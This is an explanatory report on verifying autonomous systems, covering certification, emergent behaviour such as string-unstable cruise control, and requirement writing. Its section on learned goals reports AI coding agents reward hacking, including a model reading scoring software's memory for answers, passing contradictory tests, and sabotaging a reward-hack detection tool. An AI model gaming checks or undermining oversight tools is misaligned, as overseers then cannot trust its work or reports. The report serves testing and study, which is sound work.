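# Emergent behaviour and human-machine communication in the verification of autonomous systems

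## What has to be verified, and why the usual tests fall short

Verifying an autonomous system means showing that a machine that chooses its own actions does what its makers and users require. These machines include driverless cars, drones, fleets of warehouse robots and AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They can behave in ways no one specified in advance, which engineers call emergent behaviour. The people supervising them often cannot tell what the machine is doing or why, a problem engineers discuss as human-machine communication. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation and military testing.

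### The basic terms

An autopilot that holds a heading and an altitude is automation. The *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a US Department of Defense research plan for testing autonomous machines, limits the term "automation" to well-defined tasks with predetermined responses. It defines an autonomous system as one that can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. Helle, Schamai and Strobel (2016), in *Testing of Autonomous Systems*, say that an automatic system does exactly what it is programmed to do, while an autonomous one chooses among courses of action. The boundary is disputed, as the *Technology Investment Strategy* acknowledges. Autonomy does not require machine learning, either. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a vehicle that runs entirely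 on hand-written rules can qualify as autonomous.

A specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do, and under which conditions. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification describes what people need. Suppose a delivery robot's specification tells it to stop for any object in its path. If the robot stops for every drifting plastic bag, it passes verification, but its specification fails validation. *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (National Research Council, 2014) notes that whoever sets the specification usually does the verification, while the prospective user, or someone who knows the user's needs well, does the validation.

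Every test samples from a system's state space, the set of all possible combinations of its internal conditions and inputs. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) illustrates this with a car tyre. Testing the tyre only on dry, straight, smooth asphalt would be a mistake, because drivers also meet bends, ice, other surfaces and a range of temperatures. Each combination of these conditions is a point in the state space. A test also needs an oracle, the rule or person that decides whether the system behaved correctly. A maximum stopping distance can be the oracle for a tyre, but when a car has swerved around a cyclist into an empty bus lane, the oracle may be a group of engineers who disagree with each other.

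The operator is the person who supervises the system, advises it or can take control of it. The operator's mental model is their beliefs about how the system works and what it will do next.

Emergent behaviour arises from interactions among parts, systems or surroundings, and no single part's specification states it. Tate and Sparrow give the everyday example of gridlock, which no driver intends but which results from what each driver does. Definitions differ on whether emergent behaviour must be hard to predict, which matters to a tester. Helle and his co-authors mean behaviour that nobody necessarily specified, intended or consciously implemented, while the guidebook's glossary covers patterns that are difficult or impossible to predict from the behaviour of the components. A predictable behaviour can still be missing from the specification because nobody looked for it, and better work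 before release would have caught it. Helle's wider definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much a diligent tester could have found.

### How conventional certification works

Certification is an authority's formal acknowledgement that a system meets its requirements. In civil aviation, according to Rockwell Collins and SIFT, it rests on the idea that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before operation begins. Testers feed the system known inputs and check for predictable outputs. The National Research Council described DO-178B, the software guidance then in force, as requiring extensive examination and testing of every logic path.

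Authorities assess the crew separately from the aircraft. In twentieth-century aviation, humans made almost all of the judgements, so authorities could set separate standards for aircraft and pilots with little overlap. This arrangement depends on the pilots. The council cited a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that pilots frequently mitigate safety and operational risks and that the designers of the aviation system rely on them to do so.

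Tate and Sparrow give the plainer example of a rifle, whose safety certification covers whether it will explode in the user's face, burn the user in normal operation or fire anywhere except where the user aims it. The certification does not cover the risk that a soldier will shoot at friendly forces, which armies manage through screening and training. The specification can stay short because people handle whatever is hard to specify.

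The Department of Defense's working group gave conflicting accounts of software testing in its 2015 strategy. It first wrote that current certification removes the need for trust by exhaustively testing every operational situation. Seven pages later, it called it a misguided assumption that today's software is exhaustively tested or free of defects. The later passage is more believable. Engineers use quality steps and checklists to raise confidence in software, and autonomous systems should be compared with that practice, not with a perfect one.

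### Where autonomy breaks the arrangement

Engineers have to write the requirements for an autonomous system without knowing the details of the surroundings it will work in. An action that is right in one set of circumstances is often wrong in another, so a complete specification would have to list both the actions and the circumstances. Helle and colleagues point out that this also affects safety mechanisms, because error detection compares what software does with what it should do, and engineers cannot state what an adaptive system should do in all working conditions.

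There are too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists weather, terrain, background traffic, adversaries and teammates among the factors, each with many sub-factors, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. For example, twelve factors with ten values each give 10¹² combinations, which would take about 31,700 years to test at one per second. Fast simulation can cover many of these cases, with some loss of realism. But an autonomous system may also act on what happened earlier, and two successive moments already give 10²⁴ possible sequences. Other road users make testing harder still because they and the machine react to each other.

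Large state spaces are not new, and testers have a good answer for many of them. Under the name of design of experiments, statisticians choose a small number of test points and infer what would happen in between. Nobody tests a tyre at every temperature. Tate and Sparrow set out what this inference needs:

- Testers know which parameters matter, and there are not too many of them.
- Performance changes smoothly between the tested points.
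- Where performance changes abruptly, testers know in advance where to look.

Physics supplies all of this for tyres, but no comparable theory exists for autonomy, and Tate and Sparrow expect that the conditions will generally not all hold. The guidebook illustrates why with a hypothetical car whose vision software might learn to trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The car would pass every test with ordinary stop signs, and the results would give testers no reason to try red awnings. This is probably the most serious objection to conventional testing, because more test time does not remove it.

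Conventional testing also assumes that a system will act in the field as it did in the test. Helle and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for systems that keep learning, since a machine that passed yesterday may respond differently to the same input today. This applies to fewer machines than their paper suggests, because many systems learn only during development, and learning during deployment is not yet widespread, according to the guidebook. However, some systems respond inconsistently even without learning, because of sensor noise or randomness in their software.

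Assessing the machine and the crew separately is no longer enough once the machine makes decisions the crew used to make. The National Research Council concluded that even a sound method for checking intelligent software would leave the larger task of assessing the humans, the machine and their interactions as one system. A pilot who excels in a conventional cockpit and software that performs well alone may perform badly together.

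That leaves the crew as a safety net. The 2015 working group described the operator of current systems as the ultimate monitor, kill switch and recovery mechanism for brittle automation, which cannot cope with errors or new situations. This role gets harder as machines become more capable, because operators come to rely on equipment that usually works, lose practice in the manual skill and then hesitate to step in even when the equipment is plainly at fault. Some automated flight systems also degrade gradually, with no obvious sign. In missile defence, an example from the guidebook, a person may have too little time to respond effectively.

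Responsibility for safety therefore moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester, who inherit requirements that are hard to verify. An army can show that a marksman can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by having him do it, but it does not try to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. Tate and Sparrow argue that the developer of an autonomous system may have to produce convincing evidence that the system will never shoot a civilian. In practice, this means reasonable confidence, rather than proof, that catastrophes nobody has yet identified are extremely rare.

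### Four challenges in 2015, fifteen in 2025

The 2015 strategy came from a working group of the Department of Defense's research offices, formed after the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priorities for research spending. The group identified four enduring challenges through a series of workshops. One is state-space explosion, the growth in combinations described above. Another is unpredictable environments, which add conditions that nobody has tested, including other actors who make their own decisions. The group presented the other two, emergent behaviour and human-machine communication, largely as questions.

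On emergent behaviour it started from the observation that interactions between systems and their factors may bring about unintended consequences, and asked:

- How can testers capture all the interactions between systems well enough to understand every consequence, intended or not?
- How can design methods identify or constrain harmful emergent behaviour, both during design and while the system runs?
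- What are the limits of design of experiments for generating tests when a system adapts, mixes discrete logic with continuous variables and works in an unpredictable environment?
- Since "small, seemingly insignificant factors" can interact to produce emergent behaviour, how can testers build environments and oracles faithful enough to catch it?

The group wrote that handoff, communication and interplay between operator and machine become critical to trust and effectiveness. It asked how to ensure trust when exhaustive testing before release is impossible, which factors need attention, and how engineers can define requirements for transparency and for the human and machine together. By trust it meant a person's attitude, not a property of the machine, so the aim is a well-judged level of trust, because people misuse a system they trust too much and don't use one they trust too little.

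The strategy left these questions to a research programme. The September 2025 guidebook, which cites the strategy, is a manual for working testers, and its list of challenges is much longer. The two overarching challenges are to test continuously over a system's whole life and to test the full cycle in which a machine observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The guidebook also lists thirteen specific challenges: requirements, test infrastructure, personnel, exploitable vulnerabilities, safety, ethics, data, human-autonomy teaming, black-box components, changing missions, learning during use, test adequacy and coverage, and integration with other systems.

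That list covers state-space explosion under test adequacy and coverage, and human-machine communication under human-autonomy teaming. Emergent behaviour no longer has its own heading, but is mentioned as a general feature of autonomous systems, as a risk of black-box components, and in a warning that integration testing is necessary but cannot detect all of it. This may be sensible, since the problem affects nearly every other topic, but it means that no single entry in the guidebook addresses the four questions of 2015. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook describes many test methods but does not claim that they are sufficient.

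### When the operator meets behaviour nobody foresaw

The importance of communication varies with the human's role. The guidebook distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves or rejects each recommendation, from a human on the loop, who monitors and intervenes when necessary, and from systems that run with no oversight. One machine can move between these arrangements. A driverless vehicle might travel alone on clear roads, then pull over at a construction site and wait for a remote operator to guide it through. Testers therefore also have to examine the transitions, including the case where the human never responds.

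The usual scale of automation for road vehicles comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International. At Level 0, the human does all the sustained driving. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and Level 2 automates both while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives under stated conditions, and the human may attend to other things but must take over on request. A Level 4 system is also limited to stated conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe state if no one takes over. A Level 5 system can do the same without being limited to those conditions. The human is the fallback up to and including Level 3.

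A fallback operator needs to know what has gone wrong, and here the two problems compound each other. Display designers, operator trainers and testers all work from the same specification, so a behaviour missing from it is likely to be missing from the tests, the display's messages and the operator's mental model. The construction site is an easy case because designers expected it, so the vehicle has a message for it and the operator has a procedure. If the car from the earlier example stops in traffic for a red awning, the display may well report a stop sign because that is the closest message available. A remote operator who believes the message will wait for the car to move off.

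Tate and Sparrow expect autonomous systems, alone or in interaction with people, to be more prone to undesired emergent behaviour than purely human systems. An operator can also cause such behaviour by misreading the machine and intervening. The test team may never have tried that input, and the machine may respond with further behaviour that nobody specified.

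## How behaviour that nobody specified arises

Behaviour that no specification mentions usually has an ordinary cause. Two functions in one machine may interfere with each other. A fleet of identical machines may produce behaviour that no single machine shows alone. A machine that learns may learn something its designers did not intend, and AI agents that exchange messages may develop shared conventions. A tester needs to know which cause applies, because a test that exposes one will often miss the others.

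### Functions that work alone and conflict together

Behaviour that nobody specified can arise from what engineers call a feature interaction. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, 2023) describes this as independently developed components interacting in ways nobody anticipated, with undesirable results. The classic example comes from telephone networks. Call waiting plays a tone to a subscriber when a second call arrives during the first, and call forwarding diverts a call when the line is busy. If a subscriber has both, the exchange receives two instructions for the same event, and neither feature's specification settles which one it should follow.

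Suppose one team writes a function that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, and another team writes one that keeps it away from other aircraft. Each team tests its own function and finds it correct. Then a second drone approaches from inside the area while the first is near the boundary. One function commands a move inwards and the other a move outwards. If the software adds the two commands, they may cancel, leaving the drone hovering in the path of the other aircraft, which neither team specified.

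The number of possible combinations of functions grows faster than the number of functions. A machine with 20 functions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations never matter, but the few that do are hard to find by testing because their effects may appear only in a particular situation or after a particular order of events.

A 2021 Tesla recall shows how the order of events can affect a system's behaviour. According to IET's *Nearly 12,000 Tesla vehicles recalled in the US over faulty driverless software*, an update released on 23 October 2021 affected an estimated 11,704 cars. It could break communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, both used when the car is parked. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that the neural networks processing video on the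 affected chip then ran less consistently and produced negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

The broken link was a software fault, so this is not a pure feature interaction. But the braking function acted on the readings it received, and the problem began in a function unrelated to braking. A test of emergency braking that starts from an ordinary power-up would not have triggered the problem.

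The usual remedy for a conflict is a priority rule, under which the software keeps one function active and disables the others. Chu objects that this works badly when several of the conflicting functions meet important requirements, and proposes temporarily lowering the functions' performance so that they can coexist. In the drone example, the boundary function might keep a smaller margin until the other aircraft has passed. Engineers have to write each requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal notation for how measured quantities may change over time, so that software can calculate how far to relax it. Chu demonstrated the method on drones, but it can only resolve conflicts between requirements that somebody has written down.

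### Copies of a correct machine

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and otherwise follows the car in front at a chosen time gap. It is Level 1 automation, well short of autonomy, but it is the best-documented case of a group effect because a few numbers describe each car's behaviour.

Suppose the lead car in a line briefly slows by 2 km/h, and each car behind it slows 1.2 times as much as the car ahead. After *n* cars the dip is 2 × 1.2ⁿ km/h, or about 12 km/h after ten cars. After twenty it would be 77 km/h, so city traffic would have stopped. If the factor is 0.9 instead, the dip shrinks to 0.7 km/h after ten cars. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if it damps disturbances and string unstable if it amplifies them.

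Even a factor very close to 1 matters in a long line of cars. *NOVA* (2026), a study that derives formulas for how drivers follow each other, gives a case in which each car amplifies a disturbance by only 0.65%. The disturbance grows by 14% over 20 cars and would nearly double over 100. The 0.65% applies to disturbances that repeat every 90 seconds. A car's factor varies with how often the disturbance repeats, so a single number per car is a simplification.

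The slowdown grows from car to car because each one reacts late. When the car in front slows, the follower continues at its old speed for a moment and the gap shrinks. Matching the leader's new speed would leave the gap too short, so the follower has to drop below that speed to widen it again. The next car then responds to a larger drop in speed than the follower did.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, described the following car with a short formula:

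acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − *η* − *t*ₕ*v*) + *k*₂Δ*v*

Here *s* is the gap to the car in front, *η* the gap at standstill, *t*ₕ the chosen time gap, *v* the car's own speed and Δ*v* the speed difference between the two cars. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a speed difference. The full version adds a sensor delay.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. Applied to this formula without the delay, it reduces to:

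*k*₁*t*ₕ² + 2*k*₂*t*ₕ ≥ 2

For one car at its shortest following setting, Gunter and colleagues estimated *k*₁ = 0.052, *k*₂ = 0.338 and *t*ₕ = 0.819 seconds. These values make the left side 0.59, far below 2. With the same *k* values, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, which is longer than the 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues cite from the international standard. The sensor delay makes the condition even harder to meet.

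The same car passes the obvious test of a single vehicle, which is to settle at the right gap behind a leader driving at constant speed. For this, *k*₁ and *k*₂ only need to be positive, at least while the delay is small. A stronger reaction to speed differences would also help the line of cars, but Korbmacher and colleagues say that manufacturers prioritise individual comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

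#### What road tests found

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests one car followed another, and the team fitted the formula to the recordings. According to the fitted formula, all seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following settings.

They then checked the result with real cars. Seven identical cars followed a lead vehicle at 50 mph, with cruise control at the shortest setting, and the lead vehicle slowed to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last one fell below 25 mph. The dip grew from 6 mph to more than 25 mph, a factor of just over 1.2 per car, which is close to the worked example.

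This model's cruise control also switches off below 25 mph, so it returned control of the last car to its driver during the heaviest braking in the line. Following the car ahead and switching off at low speed are both intended functions. This is arguably a clearer example of feature interaction than the Tesla recall, and it took eight cars to produce it.

The simulation, which used the formula fitted to pairs of cars, underestimated the slowdown. It predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph and keep its cruise control on. The pair tests were therefore right about stability but understated the size of the effect.

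Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, got a more mixed result from ten cars of different makes on a Hungarian test track. They measured how each dip changed along the line, without fitting a formula. On the short setting, the typical dip more than doubled from the front of the line to the back. On the medium setting it stayed about the same, and on the long setting it shrank by almost half. Over nine cars, doubling is a factor of about 1.08 per car, and halving is about 0.93.

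This conflicts with Gunter's finding that cars are unstable even at the longest setting. The two teams used different cars and speeds, and the Hungarian tests ran at only 30 to 40 km/h, where the long setting could mean a gap of more than four seconds. Gunter's team also inferred instability at the long setting from the fitted formula, because their eight-car test used only the short setting. It seems safe to conclude that commercial systems amplify dips at short gaps. Whether they also do so at long gaps depends on the car and the speed.

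On a second track, Ciuffo and colleagues asked the lead car to hold a constant speed. The end of a downhill stretch made it slow slightly and speed up again, and this variation grew along the line of cars even though nobody had braked and no car had a fault.

Newer cars have not clearly solved the problem. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of three recent cars, driven for about 3,000 km in Germany in November 2023. One of them never settled behind a steady leader, and its speed rose and fell by about 0.9 metres per second every 27 seconds. In a simulation, removing the oscillation saved that car only about 1% of its fuel. But in a simulated line of vehicles behind a leader that oscillated in this way, average acceleration and braking rose by 50% with five vehicles and more than doubled with twenty.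 The researchers note that the simulation may exaggerate the effect, since real cars may ignore small changes ahead. In the road test, however, the car behind the oscillating one did not damp the movement.

Electric cars may do better because they respond faster. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, used existing recordings to compare ten electric followers with ten combustion-engined ones, all on cruise control. The electric cars strayed from their cruising speed by a median of 0.39 metres per second, compared with 0.66 for the combustion-engined cars. But the team split every line into pairs of cars, and steady speed behind one leader is what originally misled testers. The result therefore does not settle whether a long line of electric cars would damp a dip in speed.

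#### Are people any better?

A group effect is evidence against automation only if human drivers don't produce it too. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that small disturbances faded in a line of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China, and no stop-and-go wave formed. When they simulated the same situation with cruise control, using constants from Gunter's work, six bands of slow traffic formed and grew. They suggest that human drivers leave disproportionately more space above a certain speed, and that this extra space absorbs small disturbances, whereas commercial systems keep a nearly constant time gap.

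The comparison uses real drivers but simulated machines, because no large set of recordings exists for lines of cars using cruise control. The human run also averaged about 39 km/h, and the cruise control on four of the seven car models that Gunter's team tested switches off at about that speed. Other experiments suggest the opposite. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a well-known 2008 experiment in which 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam with no obstacle or bottleneck. Gunter and colleagues cautioned that commercial systems might still amplify dips less than human drivers do. People clearly can damp a disturbance, but it would be wrong to assume that they usually do.

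Group effects can also be useful. In a later circular-track experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues review, 21 cars developed stop-and-go waves. When one car switched to automatic control with a large time gap to the car ahead, traffic became noticeably smoother.

#### Other ways for copies to interact

In a line of traffic, each car mostly reacts to the one ahead. Automated cars that meet at a junction or merge also react to each other's reactions. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a case where an automated car avoids a car that follows a fixed script. When a second automated car replaces the scripted one, with the same start and destination, the two collide. Each car plans around what it expects the other to do, and each then changes its plan. Most simulated tests put one automated car among scripted ones, so this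 kind of collision can't occur in them.

Copies can also cause trouble without influencing each other, if one event makes them all do the same thing at once. During San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, for example, Waymo's driverless cars sent a surge of requests for help. The difference matters to testers because a chain reaction needs cars close enough to affect each other, while a common trigger can involve cars on opposite sides of a city.

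### Goals that a machine learned wrongly

Engineers choose an objective for a learned system, such as a score, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. They do not specify the behaviour itself, so two kinds of error can occur. The system may find a way to score well that its designers did not want, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. Or the score may be right, but the system may learn a goal that matches it during training but not afterwards, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

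*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example of gaming, which comes from a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and its designers assumed that a high score meant racing well. The trained system found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race but scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

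The standard example of misgeneralisation comes from another video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training the system earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end.

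By 2025, researchers were finding the same errors in AI agents that write software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a larger and more varied set. METR thought the gap arose mainly because the model could see the full scoring code in the first set. In one case, the agent had to make a program run faster, but it searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials, so ignorance of the user's wishes cannot fully explain the behaviour.

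Such cases are hard to count because somebody has to decide what was cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this test oracle problem by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass is a case of gaming. On one version, built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This measures what a model does under pressure, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary work, where most tasks can be done honestly. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on the rate for some tasks.

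A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can begin to misbehave on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

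The researchers had given the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen without their help. The result about safety training is more troubling for testers, because a team that tested only conversations would have passed the model.

The two errors need different tests. A tester can detect gaming under training conditions by looking at what the system did instead of at its score, as with the boat that was on fire in the lagoon. Misgeneralisation is not visible under those conditions, because the right goal and the wrong one produce the same actions. The tester has to think of conditions in which the two goals would lead to different actions, such as moving the coin, which requires guessing what else the system might have learned.

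### Habits that form among AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups and exchange messages in ordinary language. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether such a group would form habits of its own. It used the naming game, an experiment first developed to study how people come to agree on words. The software repeatedly picked two agents from a population, usually of 24. Each agent chose a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. An agent could remember only its own last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

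The populations nevertheless came to agree on a single name, in experiments with four language models from Meta and Anthropic. Some populations favoured one name even when their agents had shown no preference for it when tested alone. The researchers also added small groups of agents that always used a different name, and a large enough group could overturn the established convention. The size needed varied widely with the model and the name.

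A calculation with invented numbers shows how a group can have a bias that its members lack. Suppose that paired agents choose between the names Q and M, and that an agent with no memory picks each half the time. After a mismatch, an agent that said Q has a 50% chance of switching to M, while one that said M has a 40% chance of switching to Q. In the first round, half of all pairs mismatch, so a quarter of the agents said Q and failed, and another quarter said M and failed. As a result, 12.5% of the whole population switches to M and 10% switches to Q. The share of M rises from 50% to 52.5% and keeps rising until nearly everyone says M.

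A tester who asks each agent for its first choice will find a perfect balance. The bias lies in how agents respond to a failure, and it shows only after they have a history. Testing a single agent with many different histories might reveal it, but the tester would have to know which histories matter.

Researchers dispute whether these conventions formed during the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models' training data had included descriptions of the naming game. In their tests, the models could identify the game's structure and state its outcome. Ashery and his co-authors replied that contamination is a fair concern but does not rule out real group dynamics, and that the dynamics they observed differed from model to model.

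The critics have a strong point about agreement itself, since a model that has learned about the game from its training data has also learned that players are supposed to converge. Memory of the literature less easily explains a preference for one arbitrary letter over another. The dispute matters more to anyone who uses language models to study human society than to someone who has to approve a group of agents for use, because a shared bias has the same consequences whether it came from the agents' interactions or their training data. The greater limitation is that matching names for points is far simpler than the work companies give to agents, so the experiment shows that group bias can occur but provides little evidence of how common it is.

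Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, explain why stricter methods are hard to apply to groups like these. The number of components is part of the difficulty, but agents also come and go, and who interacts with whom changes over time and from place to place. Engineers lack adequate ways to model these changes. Sifakis and Harel conclude that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess such a system as a whole.

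### Is "emergent" a property or an excuse?

People disagree about what "emergent" describes. One view is that it describes a property of the system, because the behaviour arises from interactions and would occur however much the engineers knew. The Department of Defense leaned towards this view in 2015, when it listed emergent behaviour separately from the lack of verifiable requirements, which it treated as a gap in engineering practice. The other view is that somebody left out a requirement or failed to work out the consequences of a design, and that calling the result "emergent" makes the oversight sound unavoidable.

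The philosopher Mark Bedau tried to make the first view precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He proposed that a large-scale behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules but can be derived from them only by simulation. This definition gives testers something definite to check, namely whether the behaviour can be derived without simulation.

Traffic researchers routinely call stop-and-go waves emergent, and no single car contains one. But for cruise control, engineers can use the inequality given earlier to predict from three numbers whether a small dip in speed will grow, without simulating a line of cars. The inequality also provides a requirement for a single car, which must not amplify the dips it receives. Ciuffo and colleagues recommended that regulators adopt requirements that guarantee string stability. At the time, manufacturers faced no such rule, because the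 law treated cruise control as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision. Critics of the word "emergent" are largely right in this case, because the behaviour was missing from the specification and engineers could have included it.

Nobody has a comparable shortcut for a population of language models. A company could require that the group not develop a bias, but an engineer could not work out from that requirement what any one agent must do. Here "emergent" does describe something about the system, at least for now, though a better theory could change that, as it did for traffic.

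Both views can mislead a tester. If emergence is a property of the system, it makes sense to fund tests of the whole system and monitoring after release, but developers may use the word "emergence" to excuse failures they could have predicted. If emergence is only a gap in the requirements, the response is to review the requirements and add a new one after each surprise. But any behaviour can be described as a missing requirement after the event, so this view gives testers little help in finding the next gap. It also encourages the belief that a long enough specification would be complete.

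Some gaps in requirements also become visible only when the machine runs. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers had formally written out 20 requirements. Some of these seemed satisfactory in simulation, but a test of the whole machine showed that they did not fit the limits of the physical hardware.

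For each mechanism, it is more useful in practice to ask what smallest test could reveal the behaviour and what requirement would have ruled it out.

| Mechanism | Smallest test that could reveal it | Requirement that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting functions | One machine with both functions active, in the order that causes the conflict | A priority or an acceptable compromise for each conflict |
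| Copies in a chain, such as cars on cruise control | Two machines and a reliable formula, with a longer line to measure the size of the effect | A limit on how far each machine may amplify a disturbance |
| Gaming the objective | One machine under training conditions, judged by its actions and not its score | A list of forbidden methods, such as altering the tests |
| Wrongly learned goal | One machine in conditions that separate the intended goal from likely substitutes | The intended result, stated for conditions outside the training data |
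| Habits among AI agents | A population whose members remember past exchanges | A limit on the group's behaviour, with no known equivalent for a single agent |

The right-hand column is easy to fill in for a behaviour that has already occurred. Before release, a tester has only the middle column and must choose which functions to combine, how many machines to run together and which wrong goals to suspect.

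## Writing requirements and searching for unforeseen behaviour before release

Engineers cannot tell whether a system has failed a test unless they have stated what it should do, so work before release begins with requirements. They then analyse hazards, choose tests, use software to search for failures and sometimes try to prove that the system meets the requirements. Each step can expose a gap in the requirements and lead the engineers to rewrite them.

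### Why requirements for autonomy go wrong

In principle, one organisation can build an acceptable system from a set of requirements and another can test it against them. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, this works for an autonomous machine's hardware, power supply and communications, but often not for its behaviour. The guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid the objects around it while it grasps a tool.

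The team may write too many requirements or too few. With too many, some may conflict. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", because a tool is an object. The engineers can list the objects to avoid instead, but no list will include everything that may turn up on a workbench, so the arm could knock over an unlisted coffee cup and still meet its specification. The team is left with too few requirements if reviewers strike out every statement about behaviour as untestable or too vague. Only a general goal then remains, and neither the designer nor the tester can tell what the system must do.

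The guidebook attributes the contradictions and loopholes to engineers' lack of expertise in autonomy. Training would help prevent these faults, but engineers also have to write down what they used to leave to the operator's judgement.

The guidebook advises engineers to state what the system should do rather than how it should do it, specify which decisions the machine makes, set measurable goals, and record the operating conditions they assume. For the arm, a better requirement might be: "While moving, the arm keeps at least 5 cm from everything except the tool it is fetching and the surface under that tool, provided that nothing else on the bench moves faster than 0.5 metres per second." This covers the coffee cup without naming it. A tester can check it by measurement, and the designer can still choose the arm's path.

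The number may still be wrong, since a 5 cm margin could make the arm useless on a crowded bench. Farrell and colleagues describe a space-debris robot whose engineers wrote its requirements in a restricted form of English with exact rules about timing. The engineers checked these requirements by analysing the software and by monitoring the robot as it ran. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, but some of the requirements, though precise, turned out not to suit the hardware.

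A bad requirement therefore becomes apparent either when the machine passes its tests and then does something nobody will accept, or when it fails a test even though everyone is content with what it did.

### Limits that any behaviour can be judged against

Even with a clear requirement, a tester may not know which action was right in a particular situation. This is the test-oracle problem, and it is worst where unforeseen behaviour is most likely. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that expected results are easier to obtain for a component's normal functioning than for abnormal conditions.

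Testers can avoid part of the problem with an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment whatever the system chooses to do. For example, a car should always be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. If *v* is its speed, *r* its reaction time, *a* its braking deceleration and *d* the visible distance, the condition is:

*vr* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop. If it approaches a parked van at this speed with only 20 metres in view, it breaks the rule that it must be able to stop within the distance it can see, whether or not a child steps out. Engineers can agree on whether the car could have stopped, even if they disagree about whether it should have swerved into an empty bus lane. Software can also check the rule in millions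 of simulated runs without a person judging each one.

Testers can also compare the outputs of paired tests, a method software engineers call metamorphic testing. The tester runs a scene, changes one thing whose effect on correct behaviour is known, and runs it again. Suppose a car slows to 38 km/h for a pedestrian in a pale coat and to 47 km/h for the same pedestrian in a dark one. The tester doesn't need to know which speed is correct, because the coat's colour should make no difference, but does need to know how much the speed varies between identical runs. If it varies by 2 km/h, a gap of 9 km/h is a finding.

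This method could catch the guidebook's hypothetical car that stops for a certain shade of red. A tester is unlikely to think of red awnings, but could much more easily think of the requirement that a shopfront's colour should not affect the car. Software can then test this by recolouring every building in a simulated street.

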